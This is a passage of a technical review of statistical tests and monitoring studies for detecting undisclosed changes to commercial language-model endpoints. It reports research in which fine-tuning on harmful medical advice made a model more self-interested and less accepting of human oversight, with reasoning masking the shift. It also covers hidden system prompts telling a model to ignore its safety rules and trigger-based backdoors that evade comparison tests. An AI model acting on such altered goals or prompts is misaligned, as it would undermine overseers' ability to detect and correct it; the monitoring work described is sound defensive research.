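The temperature change was small, and detecting it took 18 hours and 14,400 requests. A model that picks the more likely of two tokens 80 per cent of the time at temperature 0.7 would pick it about 83 per cent of the time at 0.6. No single fingerprint was enough to raise the alarm, which came only after evidence had accumulated across fingerprints.

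Leshin and colleagues saw one alarm per change and none before or after it. This is encouraging, but a few hours without false alarms around each change can't establish a low false-alarm rate for a monitor that runs for months. The shared baseline is a particular concern because an unusual baseline sample would make every later fingerprint look slightly different from it, and the successive p-values would not be independent evidence. The paper doesn't explain how the system allows for this. Running the monitor for a long time on an unchanged endpoint would measure the effect.

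### Comparing tokens position by position

*Model Equality Testing* works on the text itself, without scores or embeddings. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. If each word is a token, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" have a similarity of 2.

This choice has a consequence that is easy to work out. Take one token at one position, and let a be the share of old answers that have it there and b the share of new answers. The average number of matches it contributes is a² between two old answers, b² between two new ones and ab between an old and a new one. MMD combines them as a² + b² − 2ab, which is (a − b)². So, up to a constant factor:

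squared MMD = Σ over positions and tokens (old share − new share)²

The test therefore compares how often each token appears at each position. It detects any change in these frequencies, but it ignores how tokens combine. If a model answers "yes, always" half the time and "no, never" the other half, and an update makes it answer "yes, never" and "no, always" equally often instead, the MMD is zero. The paper acknowledges that the measure can be zero for two different distributions and accepts this in return for power in small samples. A measure that counts only identical answers is zero only when the distributions are the same, but small samples of long answers may contain no identical pairs.

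The main experiment used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a Wikipedia passage. Answers were limited to 50 tokens and generated at a temperature of 1. The researchers compared five Llama and Mistral models with altered copies. Some copies stored their weights in 4, 8 or 16 bits instead of 32, and others carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, the median power was 77.4 per cent. The 16-bit copies were much harder to detect than the rest.

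The test also detected light fine-tuning. After Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,000 examples in a single pass, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. A test on ordinary prompts can therefore sometimes reveal training on an unrelated subject.

Customers usually receive text rather than tokens, so *Model Equality Testing* repeated the comparison character by character. This reduced the test's power against quantization and watermarks. Among 13 models, the test still detected every replacement of one model by another in every trial, except within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.1 8B in only 75 per cent of trials, and a provider might replace the larger model with the smaller one to save money.

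Comparing characters by position also makes the test fragile, because one extra character at the start of an answer shifts all the others. In Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the MMD test flagged one provider's Mistral model in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21 per cent of trials.

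### Quantized copies and honest copies

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran the MMD test again and got much worse results. On smaller models with 8-bit weights, its power never exceeded 20 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, the rate at which it would raise alarms by chance. It did better on larger models, but its power there also fell to about 5 per cent when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy.

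If only a fifth of the answers come from another model, every difference in token frequencies is a fifth as large as it would be if all of them did, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many answers. The Wasserstein distance W1 between the two distributions would also be a fifth as large, so switching to it wouldn't remove the problem.

The low power against unmixed 8-bit models is harder to reconcile with *Model Equality Testing*, which found the test weak only against 16-bit copies. The two papers used the same number of prompts, answer length and temperature, but calculated p-values differently. Cai and colleagues reshuffled the answers. *Model Equality Testing* drew extra samples from the reference model, but reports that reshuffling gave the same trends. The cause of the disagreement is unclear.

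Results from Zhu and colleagues are closer to the pessimistic ones. Their own method, the rank-based uniformity test, needs a trusted local copy of the model. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor takes one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. The auditor then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are to the local copy. A token scores low if it was the copy's first choice at that point and higher if it was far down the list. (The exact score is the average logarithm of the token's rank.)

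For each prompt, the auditor next finds the percentile of the endpoint's answer among the 100 local ones. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so the 100 percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A Cramér–von Mises test checks this by adding up the squared gaps between the sorted percentiles and an even spread. Because the auditor sends each prompt only once and the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the audit and switch to the genuine model while it runs.

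Zhu and colleagues compared this test with MMD and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, giving each test 100 answers from the endpoint. The table shows power averaged over all possible mixtures, from no altered answers to only altered answers. A test that raised an alarm 5 per cent of the time regardless of the answers would score 0.05.

| Altered model | Rank-based test | MMD | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
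| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With 100 answers, no method reliably detected 8-bit storage. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules were far easier to detect, and all three tests scored above 0.75 on every such prompt.

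The last column shows how pooling prompts can weaken a test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used the same answers and scores as the rank-based test but pooled all the prompts, so differences between prompts could hide the effect of the update. For Gemma's 4-bit copy, ranking each answer only against others to the same prompt raised the test's score from 0.02 to 0.39.

Stability Monitor caught an 8-bit model at once, but it used eight times as many answers, all short and from a fixed set of prompts, and it tested a different model. One success on one model doesn't overturn the other results. Evidence from single answers also suggests that quantization changes a model's output only slightly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, and none could tell a quantized model's answer from the original's more than 52 per cent of the time. A test that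 pools hundreds of answers can still find a difference too small to show in any one of them.

A sensitive test can also flag honest copies of a model, because these differ too. Cai and colleagues point out that the MMD between the original weights and a reputable provider's copy can be quite large, simply because the two run on different inference software. When Zhu and colleagues moved the same Llama model from one type of graphics card to another, the MMD test raised an alarm in 14 per cent of trials and their own test in 9 per cent, both above the intended 5 per cent. These alarms may be correct for someone who wants to know whether anything has changed, but a customer who suspects fraud needs to know how far apart honest copies usually are before treating an alarm as evidence.

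### Word counts, sentiment and similarity of meaning

Dima and colleagues use the simplest of these methods, applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to one text feature at a time. They asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They built pairs of text collections, one with slightly more text from the newer model than the other, to imitate an update that arrives while a monitor is still collecting text.

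Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts in each collection, it detected a 3-percentage-point difference in the mixture 97 per cent of the time but never detected a 2-point difference. Testing all the features together with a Bonferroni correction detected differences as small as 4 points. An embedding reduced to a single number detected a 10-point difference only half the time.

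Word count probably did well because the newer model wrote much longer texts. Based on the totals in the paper, the newer model's texts averaged about 284 tokens and the older model's about 107. A monitor that tracked average length might have done just as well.

The same doubt applies to a second experiment, in which Dima and colleagues added a line to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B. The line told the model to ignore a statement that it was the saddest model ever or, in another version, the happiest. They generated 3,000 book reviews under each condition and scored their sentiment from −1 to 1. The mean fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line and, oddly, to 0.48 with the happy one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separated all three sets of reviews.

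Based on the reported means and standard deviations, a comparison of averages would also have separated the three versions. The averages differ by about 11 standard errors between the original and the sad version, 7 between the original and the happy version, and 4 between the two altered versions. For the two altered versions, comparing averages gives a p-value below 0.0001, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives 0.003. When an update mainly moves the average, a test that also covers every other kind of change can be weaker than a comparison of averages.

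Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use embeddings to compare the meanings of answers from before and after a change. They collect two lists of similarities, one between pairs of old answers and one between old and new answers. If the change has no effect, the lists should look alike. They measure the difference between the lists with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores how far apart two similarity values are. To get a p-value, they reshuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an answer aren't independent.

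Rauba and colleagues put a health question to GPT-4 and told it to act as various characters. None of the four medical roles changed its answers significantly. Of the four other roles, the comedian and the conference reviewer did, but the child and the robot from the future did not. In another demonstration, they kept the prompt and replaced GPT-4 with other models, only two of which gave significantly different answers. They interpret this as a sign that the remaining models align with GPT-4, but a monitor meant to detect a change of model would have missed those replacements. The paper describes its scope as conceptual, and its demonstrations don't establish the method's statistical power.

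### Surprises the experiments didn't include

Most of the altered models were open ones with fewer than 15 billion weights, because researchers can change those and run them cheaply. Results from these models may not carry over to much larger commercial models. Even in these experiments, Cai and colleagues found 8-bit storage easier to detect in larger models.

The researchers also knew what they had changed. Richter and colleagues trained models on unsafe answers and then measured toxicity, a natural choice given that training. Someone monitoring a deployed model has to choose scores and prompts before the change, and none of the experiments measures how often that choice is wrong.

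The timing of the changes also made them easier to detect. In most of the experiments, the new model differed from the old one from the first answer, but in practice an endpoint may stay the same for months before it changes. In the toxicity example above, 100 prompts to an unchanged model would typically cut the bettor's wealth to about 0.08 if φ stayed the same. After a change, the test would then need about 90 prompts instead of 50 to raise an alarm. In the Stability Monitor experiments, the changes did come in the middle of a run, but only after a few fingerprints. Each change was also sudden and complete, so these experiments did not test slow drift.

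Finally, no experiment included a behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed for such backdoors. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a run of 4,000 random prompts will miss it two times in three, and a fixed set of prompts will miss it every time unless one of them contains the trigger. When a provider installs a backdoor by fine-tuning, the training might also shift ordinary answers enough for a sensitive test to detect, as training on code did in *Model Equality Testing*. But a provider could instead add a rule to the serving software that switches models only when the trigger appears. All other answers would then come from the same distribution as before, so comparing them could not reveal the rule.

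## Experiments comparing summary scores with distribution tests

Few of the experiments on altered models used both a summary score and a distribution test, so it is seldom clear which detects more changes. TinyChange, a benchmark from the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, allows that comparison. It turns one model into 58 altered versions, many barely different from the original. The researchers applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 variants.

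### Accuracy, whole responses and logprobs on the same variants

TinyChange alters a model by fine-tuning it, pruning it (removing some of its weights) or adding random noise to every weight, each at a range of strengths. The mildest fine-tuning is a single training step on one conversation, and the mildest pruning removes one weight in 1,024. The training conversations are real exchanges between users and GPT-4. The training is hard to notice because these conversations resemble what such models already write.

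The researchers ran three tests on every variant. The first used a summary score, accuracy on 100 multiple-choice abstract algebra questions. The second was the MMD test from *Model Equality Testing*, applied to 50-token responses to 25 prompts. The third, their own method, averaged the logprobs of the first token after the prompt "x". Each test compared ten outputs per prompt from the original model with ten from the variant. They also compared the original with itself to see what each test produces when the model hasn't changed.

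They scored the tests by AUC, which Baidya and colleagues call AUROC. Here it is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. A test that is no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The score doesn't depend on the alarm threshold.

| Test | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
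| Accuracy on each algebra question | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| MMD on whole responses | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |
| Average first-token logprobs | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |

The costs are based on collecting one new answer per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Collecting ten new answers per prompt takes ten hours at this rate, so running a full test on new answers every hour would cost about ten times as much.

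The summary score clearly outperformed the distribution test here, but the researchers used a favourable version of it. They averaged the sizes of the changes on individual questions, so gains and losses couldn't cancel as they can when one overall accuracy is compared with another.

The accuracy test also ran at a temperature of 0.1 and the MMD test at 1, so chance affected the MMD test far more. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models with a wider range of alterations, and added versions of both tests at temperature 0. MMD reached an AUC of 0.88, at $67 a year, and no version of the accuracy test did as well. Which test does better therefore depends on the settings, and the first result is weak evidence that accuracy is the better measure.

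The advantage of logprobs over accuracy is also uncertain overall because the two intervals overlap, but the gap was large on pruned models. To reach an AUC of 0.9, the logprob test needed at most 1/1,024 of the weights to be removed, compared with 1/16 for the accuracy test and 1/2 for the MMD test.

All three tests performed poorly at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, partly because LoRA changes a model so little. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

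### What the logprob test measures

In reply to the letter "x", the provider returns the logprobs of the likeliest first tokens, usually up to 20 of them. These values fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the monitor averages each token's logprob over all the requests in a period. The test statistic is the average size of the change:

S = average over tokens of |mean logprob before − mean logprob after|

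When a token is missing from one of the returned lists, the monitor assigns it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Tracking logprobs can reveal a small change with far fewer requests than counting sampled tokens. Suppose an update lowers one token's logprob from −0.50 to −0.52, which reduces its probability from 60.7 to 59.5 per cent. A monitor that only counted sampled tokens would need about 26,000 answers from each period, before and after the update, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the logprob fluctuates by about 0.01 between requests, ten logprob readings from each period are enough.

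The winning test compares averages, as a summary score does, but it averages the model's probabilities for the first token, which a distribution test would normally have to estimate from samples. Its advantage comes from this richer information, so the result doesn't show that averages are a better way to compare the same set of answers.

The benchmark also did not test Wasserstein distance. The MMD test uses a crude similarity measure that counts matching tokens, and a Wasserstein distance built on embeddings might have done better or worse. Every TinyChange variant has altered weights, so the results don't cover changes to the system prompt or serving software.

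The researchers found that longer prompts barely helped. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x". However, a test of the first token could miss a change if a provider shortened answers at busy times by making the end-of-text token more likely, because this might leave the first token unchanged.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

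Many providers don't return logprobs, so Chauvin and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the output text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest probability.

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. If two tokens lead the rest and their logits differ by g, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)) at temperature T. The table shows how that probability changes when an update increases g by 0.01.

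| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | Gap of 0.1 before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.2% | 52.5% to 52.7% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | 73.1% to 75.0% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | 99.995% to 99.998% |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | no visible change |

At a temperature of 1, the update barely changes the values in either column. At very low temperatures, it completely breaks the tie between tokens, but it has no effect on a prompt where one token was already ahead.

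The general rule compares the size of the change with the chance variation in one sampled token. If the leading token has probability p, a small increase δ in the gap raises p by about δp(1 − p)/T. The chance variation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ δ√(p(1 − p))/T

For a prompt with two tied tokens, p is ½, so the ratio is δ/(2T), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. For any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T, so the ratio falls to zero. The paper proves this more generally, for any number of tied tokens and almost every direction in which an update could move the weights.

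Exact ties between logits are common enough to find, even though logits can take so many values that ties should almost never occur. The researchers attribute this to rounding and to small fluctuations in the arithmetic between requests. They sent each of the nine models 20,000 very short prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and kept the prompts that produced more than one first token. If two tokens are tied, three tries have a 75% chance of revealing the tie. The search found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model.

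To check for a change, B3IT sends five border inputs three times each and compares the results with 50 earlier answers to each input. It computes the total variation distance for each input and averages the five values. Total variation is one of the simplest distances between distributions, and with only two tokens it is just the change in one token's share. B3IT's sensitivity comes from its choice of inputs and temperature.

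Using several prompts also reduces false alarms. If a tie is intact, three sampled answers will still all match a quarter of the time, making the tie look broken. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. The researchers found that sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times, at the same cost.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the best other method that needs only text reached 0.61 at that price. After only one step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87, close to the logprob test's.

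### Gains that hide losses

The accuracy test in TinyChange kept the questions separate, but most published comparisons of model versions report one overall score. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examined how much change such a score can miss. The study gave two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each model every question ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

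To find out which questions produced these gains, Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's measurement error. Cacioli applied it to questions instead of patients, dividing the change in each question's pass rate by a standard error. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

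By this measure, Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and worse on 254. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score rose by only 2.8 points. The Llama pair showed the same pattern, though the paper gives two different counts of changed questions, 426 and 591. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law, so a law firm that upgraded Qwen because of its better overall score would have chosen a model that was worse for its purposes.

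These counts are probably too high. The index uses the same standard error for every question, and for both pairs it counts a change of two answers in ten as reliable. But when a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers from that same model will differ by two or more about half the time. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that Qwen's 254 losses were within the range that shuffling produced. This check can't show how many of the changes are noise, because its upper limit of 299 is what one gets by keeping all 560 changes and randomising only their direction.

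The larger changes are much harder to explain by chance. About 472 of Qwen's 560 changed questions moved by at least four answers in ten. At most 306 of these were improvements, so at least 166 questions got worse by that much, while chance alone would produce fewer than 40 such drops on average. The main conclusion therefore still holds, at least for Qwen.

Asking each question once would not have been a good substitute for asking it ten times. For the Llama pair, single answers at temperature 0 missed 42 per cent of the questions that the index counted as changed, and a quarter of the questions whose single answer flipped showed no reliable change over ten answers.

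This evidence counts against a single overall score, but it doesn't favour Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance gives no more information than a pass rate for each question, and it would also have missed the losses if computed on pooled answers.

### The same model with its reasoning on and off

An overall score can also dilute a change enough to hide it, as in Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven dimensions of behaviour. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.5-9B on harmful medical advice lowered the share of acceptable answers by about 18 points on questions about self-interest and about 16 points on questions about accepting human oversight. With the seven dimensions weighted equally, these two drops alone would lower the overall score by about 5 points. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so there was no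 clear evidence of a change in it.

Picking the dimensions that moved most tends to exaggerate the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study. On these, self-interest dropped by 12 points, not 18.

The finished instrument has 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on oversight, each in six paraphrases, plus 35 harmful requests. The self-interest questions test whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. A second language model classifies the answers, and the score is the share that are acceptable. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so counting each one separately would have made the results look more precise than they are. The statistical analysis therefore uses the question as the independent unit.

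Each version of a model answered every question twice, and comparing the two sets of answers provided the null test. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points even though the model had not changed. Most of this noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The classifier accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of it, so adding questions would improve the measurement more than a better classifier would.

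Kaplan then created changes of known strength to check the measurements. Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 medical questions with answers, and only the share of harmful answers varied. Kaplan compared each fine-tuned model with a copy trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The table shows how far the share of acceptable self-interest answers fell, in percentage points.

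| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the instrument could reliably detect a fall of about 3 points, but it detected no change until 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, so it could only detect falls of about 6.5 to 9 points. It still detected the change at a much lower harmful share, because the change was much larger. At a harmful share of 75 per cent, the same weights gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off.

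In a separate run on the 75 per cent version, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, cutting the fall from 21 points to 5, although most of that reasoning was unfinished. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to hide some of the change, but that result is less certain.

Kaplan had another model rate the stored answers from 1 to 7, but this finer score did not solve the problem. With reasoning on, the average rating for the 75 per cent version differed from the reference model's by only 0.02. Since 97 per cent of the reference model's answers already had the top rating, a Wasserstein distance between the two sets of ratings would probably have added little. A distribution test on the full texts might have found a difference, but nobody ran one.

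In all of these experiments, the settings and prompts seem to matter at least as much as the statistic. Lowering the temperature to 0 helped the MMD test, B3IT depends on finding the right prompts, and switching off the reasoning revealed a change that did not show up in two kinds of score. A monitor should test a model in more than one configuration before using a more elaborate distance. If customers can switch the reasoning off, that configuration needs its own baseline sample.

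### Alarms for harm and alarms for any change

A test that detects every change in behaviour will also detect many harmless ones. In Kaplan's experiments, the unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, it did so at least once on 30 per cent of the prompts, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40 per cent. Counting unfinished answers would have detected both updates immediately, but could hardly have distinguished the dangerous one from the other.

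Internal measurements of the model had a similar weakness. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted an internal measure of power-seeking without making the model's answers more self-interested. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a warning system should ignore harmless changes, because false alarms cost money and cause delays. They consider a fixed model whose inputs change, but their test measures only how often the model is wrong, so it works equally well when the model itself changes.

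The user first picks a measure of loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerance. From a set of labelled baseline answers, the test computes an upper confidence limit on the old error rate. As new labelled answers arrive, it keeps updating a lower confidence limit on the current error rate, one that stays valid however often the user looks at it. The test raises an alarm when

lower limit on the current error rate > upper limit on the old error rate + tolerance

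Suppose a model was wrong on 10 per cent of 1,000 baseline answers, and the upper confidence limit on its baseline error rate is 12.5 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds only when the lower confidence limit on the current error rate is above 17.5 per cent. If each limit fails with a probability of at most 2.5 per cent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This holds even if the data keep drifting, provided the user chooses a suitable kind of confidence limit.

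Podkopaev and Ramdas limit only how much worse the scores may get, so an update that halves the error rate never triggers their alarm. The tolerance in Richter and colleagues' betting test, by contrast, limits how far the scores may move in any direction. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem, and its expected delay before an alarm is shorter when the loss increases more.

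People sometimes misjudge which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently pushed the network's error rate past the tolerance, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person.

Earlier work on images showed how easily a sensitive test finds harmless differences. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested the standard division of a well-known collection of handwritten digits into training and test images. The division is supposed to be random, but the two parts differed significantly. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right, which made no practical difference to a classifier.

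The same study supports comparing a few relevant numbers instead of the raw data. The best method ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with a Bonferroni correction, on each of the ten category probabilities from an existing image classifier. With 1,000 new images, it detected 70 per cent of the simulated shifts. The best version of MMD detected 61 per cent, and tests on the raw pixels detected about 55 per cent. The classifier's outputs probably worked well because it had already learned which features of an image matter. Results on small images in 2018 may not carry over to long texts, but they are consistent with the success of per-question accuracy in TinyChange.

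The main objection to tracking only harm is that somebody has to define the harm beforehand, so a harm nobody has thought of has no score and no labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also needs correct labels for at least some new answers, and for open-ended text that means paying someone, or trusting another model, to grade them. Kaplan concedes that the instrument has the same kind of limit, because it can't detect a change in a tendency that none of its questions cover.

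With reasoning off, fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice didn't make it more self-interested, so a company that monitored only self-interest would have approved the update. But the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because the comparison was unplanned and the set of requests was small. A general test for change would have given the company a reason to look further.

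A monitor can therefore combine the two approaches by running a cheap test for any change every hour, and running the expensive tests for particular harms only when the cheap one raises an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their logprob test as the cheap test. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin adds that small changes are fine as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check whether their own applications still work.

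An alarm from the first token after "x" doesn't show which harm to look for. To narrow the search, Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to tell old data from new, then have people label only the examples it most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this required labels for 1/100 to 1/1,000 of the samples. With a language model, such a classifier might mostly detect a new greeting or a change in formatting. If the same update also made the model invent a refund policy in one of every 500 answers, the selected examples could easily include none of those answers.

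## What monitoring of commercial endpoints has found

People who monitor commercial endpoints usually don't know what changed or when, unlike researchers running a controlled experiment. Several groups have monitored these endpoints using summary scores, logprobs or distances between output distributions. None of the studies below used Wasserstein distance, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it would work.

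### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, used summary scores to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered the versions separately, so the researchers knew that the models differed. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

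*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The coding score had fallen by 42 points because the June version had started to put extra text around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed that text, the share of working programs rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June.

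The critics also noted that the first version of the study tested only prime numbers. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". Chen and colleagues later added their own composites, and accuracy still fell to 51 per cent. The results probably disagree because the two sets of composites differed. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas most numbers drawn at random are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March model may have correctly identified these as composite.

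Either way, the behaviour had changed, and measuring reply length alone would have detected it. GPT-4's average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4.

### Hourly logprobs from 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, using the average log probabilities of the first token. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint monitored for a year.

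| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
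| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Most of these rates are very uncertain. DeepSeek's zero comes from one endpoint over about a month, so it provides almost no information about the true rate. OpenAI's zero is more informative because, if changes arrive independently at a steady rate, 6.9 endpoint-years without a change suggest a true rate below about 0.4 a year. On the same assumption, the rate for Fireworks could be from about 1 to 4 a year. The uncertainty is larger if a provider tends to update many endpoints at once.

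The rule for flagging a change was much stricter than the test in the TinyChange experiments. Each hour, the researchers compared the last 24 readings with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if the average logprob difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning, which the method could detect in controlled experiments, would probably have fallen far below this threshold. The rule would also miss a drift so slow that each day's readings look like the previous day's.

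The study had good reason to be strict, because hourly checks over 42.8 endpoint-years amount to about 375,000 comparisons. If unchanged endpoints raised an alarm only once in 10,000 comparisons, they would have produced about 37 alarms, as many as the study found. This calculation is rough because the comparisons overlap. The 12-standard-deviation rule makes so many false alarms unlikely, but nobody has measured its actual false-alarm rate.

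The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed a specific detection. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The 37 suspected changes probably differ a lot in importance. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. On a Crusoe endpoint, a different token became the most likely. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so there were at most 35 separate events.

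The sample also leaves out most of the market. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, only 23 per cent of reachable endpoints returned logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes the one-token method more expensive there.

### Border inputs on 53 endpoints

B3IT, the later method from Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the text of an answer. The researchers searched 93 endpoints for prompts to which the model gave varying answers, and found at least one on each of the 53 endpoints they then monitored. They sent each prompt three times a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average total variation distance from the baseline stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

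Eight endpoints met this condition. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate found with logprobs, even though the rule excludes temporary changes and any change in the first or last four days. The rate may be higher because B3IT's alarm is more sensitive or because different endpoints were monitored, but eight changes are too few to tell.

One of the eight changes has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026, Together AI announced in its changelog that requests for Mistral 7B would now go to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Customers who still requested Mistral 7B and hadn't read the changelog would have got the new model without knowing it. Two other changes affected DeepSeek V3 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had replaced that model with DeepSeek V3.1 on 23 January, so the researchers suspect that the other two companies did something similar. They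 offer no explanation for the remaining five.

At these endpoints' prices, hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. Monitoring summary scores has been much harder to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. Its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### One model from several providers

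Leshin and colleagues used Stability Monitor, which measures the energy distance between embeddings, to compare providers of the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, they found no change on the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's creator. On DeepInfra's endpoint, nearly every fingerprint triggered a change event.

A plausible explanation for the alarms is that DeepInfra spread requests over machines with different hardware or software, since it is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. The share of requests going to each kind of machine probably also kept changing, perhaps with demand. If the shares were fixed and requests were assigned at random, every fingerprint would come from the same mixture, and the monitor should raise no alarms. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that at such endpoints it is hard to distinguish a change from constant mild instability. They don't report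 whether DeepInfra's answers were any worse.

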